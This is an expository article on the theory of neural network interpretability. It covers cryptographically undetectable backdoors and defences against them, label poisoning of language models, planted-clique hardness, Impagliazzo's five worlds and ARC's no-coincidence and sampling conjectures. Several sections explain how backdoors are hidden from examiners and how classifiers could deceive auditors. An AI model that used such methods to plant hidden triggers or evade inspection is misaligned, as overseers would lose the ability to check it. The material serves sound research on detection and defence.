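An altered tree, however, needs a long path. Suppose the trigger reaches depth j in the original tree and depth k in the altered one. The two trees give different answers on every input that follows the trigger's path in both, and such inputs make up at least 1/2^(j+k) of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most 1 in 2^60 inputs, j + k must be at least 60. Since the trigger is random, j is almost certainly below 30, so k must be above 30. A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 30 or more will almost always be right.

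The check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no other examples. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it uses the structure of the computation and not just its outputs. They see such defences as a promising direction but have few examples. Looking for unusual activity at each gate of a Boolean formula can fail. Thomas Read found a formula whose gates each receive every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, yet it differs from a much simpler formula on only one input.

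### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands to remove invisible germs. The defender uses the suspect model to produce new answers that do not depend on which accurate model the trainer supplied.

Their definition of security starts from a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which depends only on the true data. A method is secure if its output is essentially the same as a model from this distribution, whatever accurate model the trainer supplied.

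Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule and the model is very nearly right on most inputs. The defender needs an answer for an input x* that an attacker may have chosen. The defender draws two random inputs that lie on a line with x* and runs the model on those rather than on x* itself. If they are 2 and 4 units from x* in the same direction, and the model gives 7 and 9, extending the straight line gives 5 at x*. The model may also be wrong on one of the random inputs, so the defender repeats the process and takes the median result.

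The defender has to choose the pairs so that each input on its own looks like an ordinary random one. Otherwise, the model could be accurate on average and still be wrong on all of the chosen inputs.

The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of features n, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But extending the line can magnify the model's errors by a factor also proportional to n. For polynomial rules of degree k, the factor grows like (nk²)^k, so the supplied model would have to be extremely precise. With 100 features and degree 3, the factor is about 7 × 10^8, ignoring constants.

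These methods clean one answer at a time, but another method in the paper replaces the whole model when the inputs are binary and uniformly random. It relies on the fact that any function of binary features is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd number of features in some set are on. The rule "exactly one input is on" from the seven-neuron network is a single parity.

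If every parity in the true rule has a large enough weight, every sufficiently accurate model also gives those parities noticeable weight. The defender finds the parities by querying the supplied model, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The attacker cannot influence either result. For decision trees of depth log₂ n on n features, this takes polynomial time. The standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes about n^(log₂ n) steps, or 10^30 for 1,000 features.

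The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy on a modest sample, but generally has to assume that the true data has structure that allows cleaning. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because cleaning a model cannot in general be easier than training a new one if the method must work for every data distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show this using a 2009 theorem by Feldman. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists as an open question whether natural language has any such structure.

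These methods do not contradict the impossibility result for circuits, which applies when the attacker chooses the data distribution and the defender must work out the original function's exact answer. The methods use naturally occurring data, and they only need each answer to be harmless and the answers to be accurate on average.

A simpler method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. The defender must know roughly how much a trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use larger changes, or corrupt all the inputs around a target. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also consider training the network a little further as a defence, but prove that black-box backdoors can survive this. It is not known whether their white-box backdoors can.

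### Controlling how the network is trained

Another option is to prevent tampering by requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure with random numbers supplied by someone else. This would block the white-box attacks in both the 2022 and 2026 theorems, because the altered procedures differ from the honest ones only in their random numbers. But such proofs still require too much computation for large models, and as Alam and Saalmann point out, they do not prevent a trainer from using false data.

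An attacker who can influence only the labels in the training data is less powerful. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a rule that decides which inputs are triggers and affects the network only through those labels. If training can install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot install, through labels alone, a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

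Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggers and non-triggers. An auditor who has never seen a trigger cannot use the theorem, so it does not make the backdoor detectable.

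### What undetectability rules out

| Task | What the theorems imply |
|---|---|
| Telling altered networks from clean ones by inspection | Ruled out for the networks covered, apart from a small advantage under the 2026 theorem |
| Certifying that slight changes to an input cannot flip the decision | Ruled out where the white-box theorems of 2022 apply |
| Recognising a trigger when it arrives | Possible for efficiently learnable classes, but not for general circuits if obfuscation exists |
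| Reconstructing the rule for triggers | Possible from labelled examples if the rule entered only through training labels |
| Making a backdoor harmless | Possible if the true data has suitable structure |
| Extracting what the network learned about ordinary data | Not ruled out |

Where undetectability holds, no reliable verifier can efficiently certify the robustness of more than a tiny share of clean networks, even if they are all perfectly robust. A reliable verifier, such as the one Hadad and colleagues used for circuits, never certifies a false claim, so it would reject every altered network in which slight changes to the input can flip the decision. If it also certified a noticeable share of clean networks in polynomial time, an examiner could use it to tell clean networks from altered ones.

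The same reasoning limits how much an undetectable alteration can interfere with extracting knowledge from a network. Suppose an efficient tool recovers a correct rule from most clean networks, and researchers can quickly check the rule against data. The tool must then work almost as often on networks with cryptographically undetectable alterations, because otherwise its higher failure rate would distinguish them from clean networks. The recovered rule would describe ordinary data but could omit the planted behaviour, which a circuit faithful on every possible input would have to include.

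## How do the two kinds of hardness differ, and does either imply the other?

If anyone can hide a backdoor by computational means, smallest circuits must be hard to find in some networks, though not necessarily in the one with the backdoor. This is because computational hiding is possible only if P ≠ NP, and if P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds the smallest circuit in every network. Nobody has proved the converse, so smallest circuits could be hard to find even if cryptography is impossible.

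The clique problem underlies both kinds of hardness. The proof that circuit finding is NP-hard encodes graphs as neural networks, and one of the white-box backdoor theorems assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a planted clique.

### Cliques in arbitrary, random and planted graphs

Finding k vertices that are all connected to each other in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for this problem therefore fails on some graph. Different algorithms may fail on different graphs, and there does not have to be a single source of graphs on which they all fail.

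Suppose instead that the graph is random, with 1,000 people and a fair coin toss deciding whether each pair are friends. There are about 7 × 10^32 possible groups of 15, and each consists entirely of friends with probability 1 in 2^105, or about 1 in 4 × 10^31, so we expect about 17 groups of 15 mutual friends. The expected number of groups of 16 mutual friends is only 0.03, so the largest clique, meaning the largest group of mutual friends, almost always has 15 people. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the size of the largest clique among n people as 2 log₂ n to leading order. At n = 1,000 that formula gives 20, because it omits smaller terms that still matter for graphs of this size.

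A simple method picks one person, discards everyone who isn't that person's friend, picks another from those who remain, and so on. Each pick discards about half of the remaining people, so no one is left after about log₂ n picks, which is 10 here. To leading order, the largest clique is twice that size.

We can get from 10 to 15 by searching exhaustively. A random graph of 1,000 people contains about 3 × 10^11 cliques of all sizes, and a computer can list them. An arbitrary graph of 1,000 people can contain about 10^159 cliques that no further person could join. Exhaustive search is therefore much easier on random graphs than in the worst case, but it still takes more than polynomial time. A random graph of a million people has about 10^47 cliques.

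The translation used in the NP-hardness proof turns the random graph into a network of about 251,000 neurons, and 15 mutual friends into a circuit of 122. A slightly larger circuit is very easy to find. The output stays at 1 as long as 105 friendship neurons are active, and 21 people chosen at random form 210 pairs, of which about 105 will be friendships. Trying a few such groups is enough to find a circuit of 128 neurons, so all the difficulty is in getting from 128 to 122.

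In the planted version, someone draws a random graph and then makes a group of k randomly chosen people all friends. If the graph has 1,000 people and k is 200, each member of the group gains about 100 friends. Friend counts in a random graph have a standard deviation of only 16, so the 200 people with the most friends are almost certainly the planted group. If k is 20, each member gains about 10 friends, which is too few to stand out.

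Better methods succeed when k is of order √n. Kunisky and Mao describe an earlier algorithm that recovers planted cliques of about 0.61√n people or more in close to n² steps. Their own algorithm, published in September 2026, works down to about 0.33√n by counting small patterns of friendship that a planted clique makes more or less common. It takes about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November that ω is exactly 9/4, so the new algorithm takes about n^2.25 steps. It would be about as fast as the earlier algorithm if ω were 2, as many theorists had conjectured.

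Finding smaller planted cliques takes longer. We can guess one member and keep only that person's friends. A correct guess removes about half of the other people but keeps the whole clique, so the clique becomes larger relative to the square root of the number of people left. When k is of order √n, a random guess is right about once in every √n attempts, so guessing s members takes about n^(s/2) attempts. Cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n can therefore be found in polynomial time, but the exponent rises as the fraction shrinks. For a clique of 100 in a graph of a million people, Kunisky and Mao's best bound is about n^4.2, or 10^25 steps.

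No polynomial-time method is known for finding planted cliques of size well below √n, such as n^0.4. The planted clique conjecture is that none exists. The evidence is that several broad families of algorithm provably fail at these sizes, including certain random searches and methods based on low-degree polynomials. These results don't rule out every algorithm, and a proof that did would also settle P versus NP.

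### Planting a small circuit

We can translate planted graphs into neural networks, with k well below √n but above the size of the largest natural clique. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can reliably find the smallest circuits in these networks, because each such circuit would reveal a clique of k people. Finding smallest circuits would then be hard on average for at least one source of networks that anyone can sample from, which NP-hardness does not show. The 2026 paper *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* uses the same strategy in topology, translating planted clique into the task of estimating how many holes a high-dimensional shape has.

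Networks built from ordinary random graphs have no circuit that small, but no efficient examiner could reliably distinguish them from these networks. Every network in both groups copies its input, so the planter has hidden a short explanation without changing the network's behaviour.

For planted cliques, finding and detecting are equally hard. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hirahara and Shimizu that an efficient method for detecting whether a graph has a planted clique would also give an efficient method for finding it. Backdoors have no such general guarantee. An examiner might detect that a network is unusual without knowing how to trigger the backdoor.

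### Does an NP-hardness proof have an adversary too?

Someone could object that the networks in the hardness proofs also have a designer. Adolfi and colleagues chose the translation that sets their weights, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such networks. So it may seem arbitrary to call this hardness non-adversarial while calling whoever plants a backdoor an adversary.

The two kinds of hardness differ in whether they depend on a secret. The NP-hardness proof involves translating an arbitrary graph into a network. The designer can publish the graph and every step of the translation, and the smallest circuit will be as hard to find as before, and the designer may not know it either. But if the trainer of a backdoored network publishes the key, anyone can trigger the backdoor.

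However, the proof works because it can use any graph, including very unusual ones, so it does not establish anything about typical networks. For those, we would need a theorem about the distribution of networks that training produces.

The planted clique example also shows that we may not be able to tell from the finished network which kind of hardness we face. The person who planted the clique can end the search by publishing a list of its members. If the same clique had formed by itself, the network would be identical, but nobody would already have a list of its members.

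A training record is useful only if the auditor can trust it. For the white-box backdoors, the auditor needs evidence that someone other than the trainer supplied the random numbers. For a hard circuit search, even a trustworthy record may not help, because a training procedure can produce a network without identifying its smallest circuit. A description of how the network divides into simpler parts would help.

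The two kinds of hardness also differ in how easily we can check an answer. We can confirm that a small circuit reproduces the output on a given input by running it once, but confirming that no smaller circuit exists is much harder. If someone proposes a trigger and we know the correct output, we can check it by running the network. But if an examiner concludes that a network is clean, there is generally no short proof that would convince anyone else.

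| | Finding the smallest circuit | Detecting a cryptographically hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the network | Nobody in particular, since the method must work on every network | A trainer, who produces it together with a key |
| Kind of hardness | Worst case: each efficient algorithm fails on some network | Average case: every efficient algorithm fails on typical networks from the trainer |
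| Task | Search for a circuit | Distinguish altered networks from clean ones |
| Checking an answer | Easy for a circuit on one input, hard for all inputs or for minimum size | Easy for a known trigger, but a verdict of "clean" has no general check |
| Information that removes the difficulty | The circuit itself, or a suitable decomposition of the network | The key, or a training record with trustworthy random numbers |
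| Assumption | P ≠ NP | Stronger conjectures, such as the hardness of planted clique or lattice problems |

### When the deceiver has the hard problem

NP-hardness can also hinder someone who wants to deceive an auditor. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) studies image classifiers made of two programs. The first selects a feature of the image, and the second uses only that feature to decide whether the image belongs to a class. An auditor checks that the second program accepts most images in the class, and that an opponent who selects the features can rarely make it accept images outside the class. The auditor then hopes that the features reveal the real reasons for the decisions.

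The two programs could classify most images correctly by coordinating on features that individually carry no information about the class. Suppose five images are in the class and five are outside it. In the class, four images each contain a different letter, and the fifth contains only digits. Outside the class, one image contains all four letters, and the others contain only digits. If the second program accepts any letter as evidence of the class, it is right on four of the five images in each group. Yet each letter by itself is uninformative, since it appears in one image in the class and one outside it.

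Wäldchen proves that finding the most deceptive set of features is NP-hard. The proof shows that an efficient method for finding this set could also be used to find the k people with the most friendships among them, a problem that includes clique as a special case. If a further conjecture about dense groups in random graphs holds, no efficient algorithm can even get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best deception, where m is the number of available features.

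Wäldchen cautions that this does not rule out deception. The cheating programs need only one dataset on which deception is easy, and they may not need the best possible deception.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Cryptography needs hard problems that people can generate along with their solutions. A one-way function provides them, because anyone can choose a secret input and publish only the output. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that such functions exist.

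In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in which of these problems exist. The definitions in the table follow *The Observer World* (2026), and the last two columns apply them to circuits and backdoors.

| World | What is true there | Finding the smallest circuit for one input | Hiding a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Easy in every network | Statistical hiding only |
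| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on almost all instances from any efficient source | Hard in some networks, but easy in almost all that an efficient procedure produces | Statistical hiding only |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Hard on average for some sources of networks | Statistical hiding only |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Hard on average for some sources of networks | Black-box backdoors, and some white-box ones if planted clique is hard |
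| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Hard on average for some sources of networks | Also lattice-based white-box backdoors, if the lattice problems are hard |

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, the one of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds where public-key cryptography exists, but nobody has ruled out the other four.

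Heuristica matters most for interpretability. Training is an efficient procedure, so in Heuristica a fast method would find the smallest circuit for a given input in almost every network that training produces. The NP-hardness theorems would all still be true, so they don't rule out a world in which researchers can almost always solve this local version of the problem quickly.

*Quantum Pessiland* (2026) calls Pessiland a miserable world because NP is hard on average there but almost no classical cryptography exists. People could generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions. Researchers in Pessiland could therefore encounter networks in practice whose circuits are hard to find, but could not use that hardness to keep secrets.

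A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. The NP-hardness results for circuits would no longer depend on a conjecture, but cryptographic hiding still would, because Heuristica and Pessiland would remain possible. Aaronson wrote on 25 November 2026 that such a proof now felt close, after AI systems had proved a series of related lower bounds.

If planted clique is hard, one-way functions exist, which puts us at least in Minicrypt. Ghosal and colleagues built a public-key encryption scheme that is secure if planted clique is hard and a second conjecture holds. The second conjecture is, roughly, that nobody can efficiently tell a system of sparse linear equations with some errors from one with random answers. Neither conjecture, at the strengths they use, was known to give public-key encryption by itself. It is still open whether planted clique alone is enough.

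### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

The natural way to rule out Heuristica would be a reduction from the worst case to the average case. Such a reduction would turn any efficient solver for most instances of some NP problem into an efficient solver for every instance of an NP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, the first problem would then have to be hard on average.

Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found a major obstacle to this in 2006. They considered reductions that use the solver as a black box, with all queries fixed before any answers are received. According to *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026), they showed that such reductions cannot base average-case hardness in NP on an NP-complete problem unless some complexity classes that theorists believe are different are in fact equal.

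The reason is that such a reduction would provide short proofs that seem not to exist. Take a logical formula that no assignment of values satisfies. The reduction turns it into a list of questions, and the solver's answers show that the formula has no solution. In the simplest case, each question looks like a typical instance of the NP problem. Suppose we know that about 30% of typical instances have the answer "yes". Each "yes" answer has a short proof. Once we have proofs for about 30% of the questions, we can infer that nearly all the others have the answer "no", even though "no" answers have no short proofs of their own.

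So the completed list would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. If this worked for every unsatisfiable formula, "yes" answers to problems in coNP would also have short proofs, given a little fixed information such as the 30% figure. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level, meaning that adding alternations of "there is" and "for all" beyond that level would not make problems harder, and few theorists think this happens.

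Reductions that use the solver in other ways may still succeed. In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara found one that relies on the solver being an efficient program, for a problem about the length of the shortest program that produces a given text within a time limit. In 2021, he proved that if the whole polynomial hierarchy were easy on average, every problem in it could be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps even in the worst case. These results narrow the gap between worst-case and average-case hardness, but they do not derive average-case hardness in NP from P ≠ NP.

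For lattice problems, cryptographers have reductions from the worst case to the average case, so an algorithm that solved typical instances would also solve the hardest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on this for their backdoor theorem. The obstacle from 2006 concerns NP-complete problems, so it does not apply here. Cryptography uses versions of the lattice problems that ask only for approximate answers, and theorists do not expect those to be NP-complete. An efficient lattice algorithm would therefore break these backdoors without making smallest circuits easy to find.

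The assumptions behind hiding can therefore fail one at a time, and AI systems are now testing them. In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly. On 2 December, US security agencies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Neither announcement affects whether circuit finding is NP-hard.

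### What would survive if P = NP?

If P = NP, the entire polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, so a polynomial-time algorithm would find the smallest circuit in every network, whether the circuit must be faithful on one input or on every input. Counting all the sufficient circuits exactly might still be hard, since nobody has shown that P = NP makes #P problems easy. The smallest circuit could also have millions of neurons, and finding it would not make a circuit that large understandable.

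The algorithm might also be too slow to use in practice. One that took n^100 steps, for example, would still prove P = NP. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

If P = NP, computational hiding would fail. An examiner who knows both the clean and the altered training procedures could efficiently estimate how many choices of random numbers would make each one produce exactly the network being examined, then choose the more likely procedure. This would give the examiner an advantage nearly as large as any examiner with unlimited time could achieve.

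Statistical undetectability does not depend on the examiner's computing time. Even with unlimited computing time, an examiner with a single network of the kind that Bogdanov and colleagues studied would have little chance of telling whether it had been altered.

However, the backdoor would no longer give the trainer an advantage, even though how the network was made would remain secret. The backdoor lets the trainer produce pairs of inputs whose outputs are closer than any that outsiders can find. Anyone can check such a pair by running the network on both inputs, so if P = NP, anyone could also find one efficiently.

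P = NP would also help a defender who judges one input at a time. The defender could learn a rule from examples by searching for a circuit of limited size that fits them all. This search is an NP problem, so every class of polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable. By the theorem of Christiano and colleagues, every such class would also be efficiently defendable, as long as the planted behaviour is rare enough.

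## Can a network be unreadable when nobody hid anything?

NP-hardness does not show that typical networks are hard to read. The backdoor theorems are about networks that somebody altered, but one of them also has a consequence for unaltered ones. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that every network in the class they study already contains collisions (pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs), and that no efficient algorithm can find one if lattice problems are hard.

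### Collisions in an honest network

We can show by counting that collisions must exist. Suppose the first layer compresses an input of 10,000 bits into 100 numbers. If we divide the range of each number into 2^99 equal intervals, we get 2^9,900 boxes. There are 2^10,000 possible inputs, so at least two must land in the same box. Those two inputs agree on each of the 100 numbers to within about one part in 10^30 of its range. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so the final outputs are almost identical too.

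We cannot tell from the argument which two inputs collide. To find them, we would need a list of 10,000 entries, each −1, 0 or 1 and not all 0, that the first layer's random weights map close to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, under the lattice assumption, this search is intractable when only the random matrix is given. A dishonest trainer avoids the search by generating the matrix together with a collision, but when an honest trainer generates only the matrix, nobody knows a collision.

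This is average-case hardness even though nobody hid anything, which the NP-hardness proofs could not show. The random matrices behind it are also a standard tool, which engineers often use to compress data while roughly preserving the distances between data points. Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that such an ordinary component is hard in the same way as cryptographic systems, most of which need a rigid design that a small change can ruin.

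However, the result has little bearing on what the network has learned. All the hardness is in the first layer, which training never changes, so it would be the same whatever the later layers had learned, even if they had learned nothing. The colliding inputs need not resemble real data, and a tool could extract the learned rule without finding a collision. Collisions matter for claims about every possible input, such as "very different inputs always get clearly different outputs". An auditor can prove by counting that this claim is false, but has no efficient way to produce a counterexample.

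### Learning from examples and reading the weights

Other theorems are about the functions that networks compute. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, ask when an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate a network from examples. An adversary chooses the network's weights, and then random noise changes each one slightly. The algorithm receives inputs drawn from a normal distribution and the network's output for each, and has to predict the outputs for new inputs with a small average error.

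Efficient algorithms can do this for networks with one hidden layer. Daniely and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do it for all networks with two hidden layers, assuming that a simple kind of pseudorandom generator is secure. The generator starts from a secret string of n random bits and a public list of randomly chosen groups of k positions. For each group, it applies a fixed rule to the secret bits in those positions and publishes the result. For example, if the secret is 10110 and the rule is "most of the bits are on", positions 1, 2 and 4 hold 1, 0 and 1, so the generator publishes 1. A generator is secure if no efficient algorithm can reliably tell its published bits from coin tosses, which requires a more complicated rule than this one.

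The proof puts the secret into the weights of a network that takes a group of positions as its input and computes the published bit. If an efficient learner could imitate every such network, we could train it on some of the published bits and test it on the rest. It would predict the remaining bits well if they came from a secret, but no better than chance if they were coin tosses, so we could use it to tell the two cases apart and break the generator.

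The decisive neurons receive a value of either at most −1 or at least 2, and the proof uses noise small enough to shift that value by at most a half, so the neurons still give the right answer. The hardness therefore does not depend on exact weights, but somebody still has to design the network before the noise is added. Daniely and colleagues also report a 2020 result for weights drawn entirely at random from natural distributions. It applies even to networks with one hidden layer, but the adversary can choose the distribution of inputs.

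None of these results shows that a network is hard to read from its weights. They concern a learner who sees only examples of the network's behavior and tries to imitate it, while a researcher who has the weights already has the network itself. In the networks built for the proof, the secret bits determine the weights of one layer, so a reader who knew the design could probably recover the bits from those weights.

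A network can also be hard to read even when it is easy to learn. The networks that Adolfi and colleagues built from friendship graphs copy their input, which is 0 or 1, so two examples are enough to learn everything they do. But finding their smallest circuits is NP-hard. So we can't judge how hard a network is to interpret by how hard it is to learn, and a theory of unreadable networks has to assume that the person searching for circuits can see the weights.

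### Does every surprising property have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, has proposed a conjecture about such a searcher. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

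ARC makes this precise using reversible circuits, logic circuits whose gates can all be run backwards. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, 2^20 inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If C behaves like a random shuffle of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the probability of finding none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). For general n, this probability is about e^(−2^n).

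Many more circuits than this have the property, because some have it for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that such a reason always exists and that a computer can check it. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time program V, called the verifier, that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

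1. If P(C) is true, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. This was too easy to check, because the verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore the advice. Sampling fails for P(C) when n is large. When n is 100, a random circuit violates P(C) on only about one in 10^30 of the relevant inputs, so sampling would almost never find a violation.

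The verifier must sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no pattern. We then expect only one violation among the possible settings of those 2n bits, and there is about a 37% chance of none at all. When there are none, the only structure that helps explain it is that the first n bits are unchanged, so the verifier has to accept on that basis. It will then also accept the other 63% of these circuits, which lack the property. An accepted advice string is therefore evidence that the property is plausible, but not necessarily proof of it.

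Deciding whether P(C) holds is coNP-hard, so without this tolerance the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. To show the hardness, we take any logic circuit C with n input bits and build a reversible circuit C′ that receives three strings x, y and z of n bits each. C′ returns all three unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0.

Let z be all zeros. If some x makes C output 1, C′ leaves the zeros in place and the property fails. If no x does, the zeros always become ones and the property holds. So P(C′) is true exactly when C is unsatisfiable. (The word "satisfiable" in the footnote to ARC's post is a slip, but the hardness result is correct.) If a verifier never made mistakes, every unsatisfiable circuit would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Allowing the verifier to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture much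 weaker, so it could be true even if NP and coNP are different.

### An explanation can exist and be impossible to find

The conjecture implies that a short advice string exists, but not that anyone can find it. For example, suppose someone scrambles a simply structured circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides everything about a circuit except what it computes. The original circuit and the random numbers used to scramble it are a short explanation of the result. A verifier can use them to repeat the scrambling and confirm that it gives the same circuit. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit may have no efficient way to recover any part of this explanation.

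Even if we find a short explanation of a network, it may be useless. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play games by playing against itself, without a training set. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed explain everything about the network, since anyone could use them to reproduce it. This description is far shorter than the weights, but it does not show how the network chooses a move. The post suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

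If the no-coincidence conjecture is true, a network could still be unreadable in practice. If it is false, some circuits have a surprising property that no short advice can support, so even a search with unlimited time would not find any.

### From reversible circuits to neural networks

Random reversible circuits are convenient because their outputs look independent of one another. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) find that neural networks with random weights can behave the same way, depending on their activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output. In very wide and deep networks, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed values.

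The usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, has an average output of about 0.4. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the correlation between their values in the network is about 0.32 after one such step, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, approaching 1 with further steps. A deep random network with this function therefore gives similar outputs for almost all inputs. Subtracting 0.4 from every neuron's output makes the correlations shrink towards zero instead. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, already has an average output of zero.

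Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As written, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2^n inputs makes all n outputs negative with probability 1/2^n, so we expect one such input. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks have none. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks while accepting no more than 1% of random networks, which is impossible. Considering only half of the outputs would fix this, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) inputs to make them all negative, and having none would be rare.

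Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version of the conjecture is true. They think its truth would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, while its falsity would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. Either result would be indirect evidence about trained networks, since random weights contain no learned knowledge. Their theorem is also weaker than the one for reversible circuits, whose outputs are exponentially close to independent. A neural network may have to be exponentially wide to get that close.

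### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a more practical test of whether someone understands a network. *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers the task of estimating a network's average output, such as the probability that it does something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. ARC's matching sampling principle is that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well in the same amount of time.

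Knowing a network's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 10^18, and sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect one. A researcher who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

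The estimator receives the weights, an explanation no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, and a set amount of computing time. If it has time for N runs of the network, its squared error must be no larger than the error expected from averaging N random samples. It must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, its estimate may not rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. If it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, and nothing in the structure explains why, it may treat the output as known only for those 100 inputs. Someone using sampling would conclude that the network probably always outputs 1.

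This formulation has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that a list of all the answers would be too long.

The principle still implies only that an explanation exists, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a "train and explain" version. In this version, for every training procedure there is a second procedure that tracks the training and builds the explanation in a comparable amount of time. Cryptography is one reason to track training, since ARC acknowledges that obfuscated weights would make a finished network hopeless to analyze in the worst case. The post argues that it is probably infeasible to extract from the final weights everything a model has learned, but that it may be possible to record each new structure as training creates it.

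The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest successes so far with random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of these, including random logical formulas. For perceptrons with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average. It calculates the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before. But random networks have no learned structure to explain. The *Mike's-Eye View* post says that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

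Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, divides the plan into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, so that if gradient descent can find a network, a similar search can find its explanation. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error.) Christiano puts the odds of the second bet at less than even. The main evidence for it is the history of mathematics, in which people have usually been able to explain the patterns they discovered. But mathematicians, unlike gradient descent, choose problems partly because they seem explicable.

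Even complete success would not make the network readable to people. ARC expects its explanations to be about as long as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible. In a discussion below the post, Christiano says an explanation of a chess-playing network should predict how often it wins, but would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human. This could be enough for safety, where the aim is to predict dangerous behaviour, but microscope AI needs knowledge that people can use.

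### What counts as something to explain?

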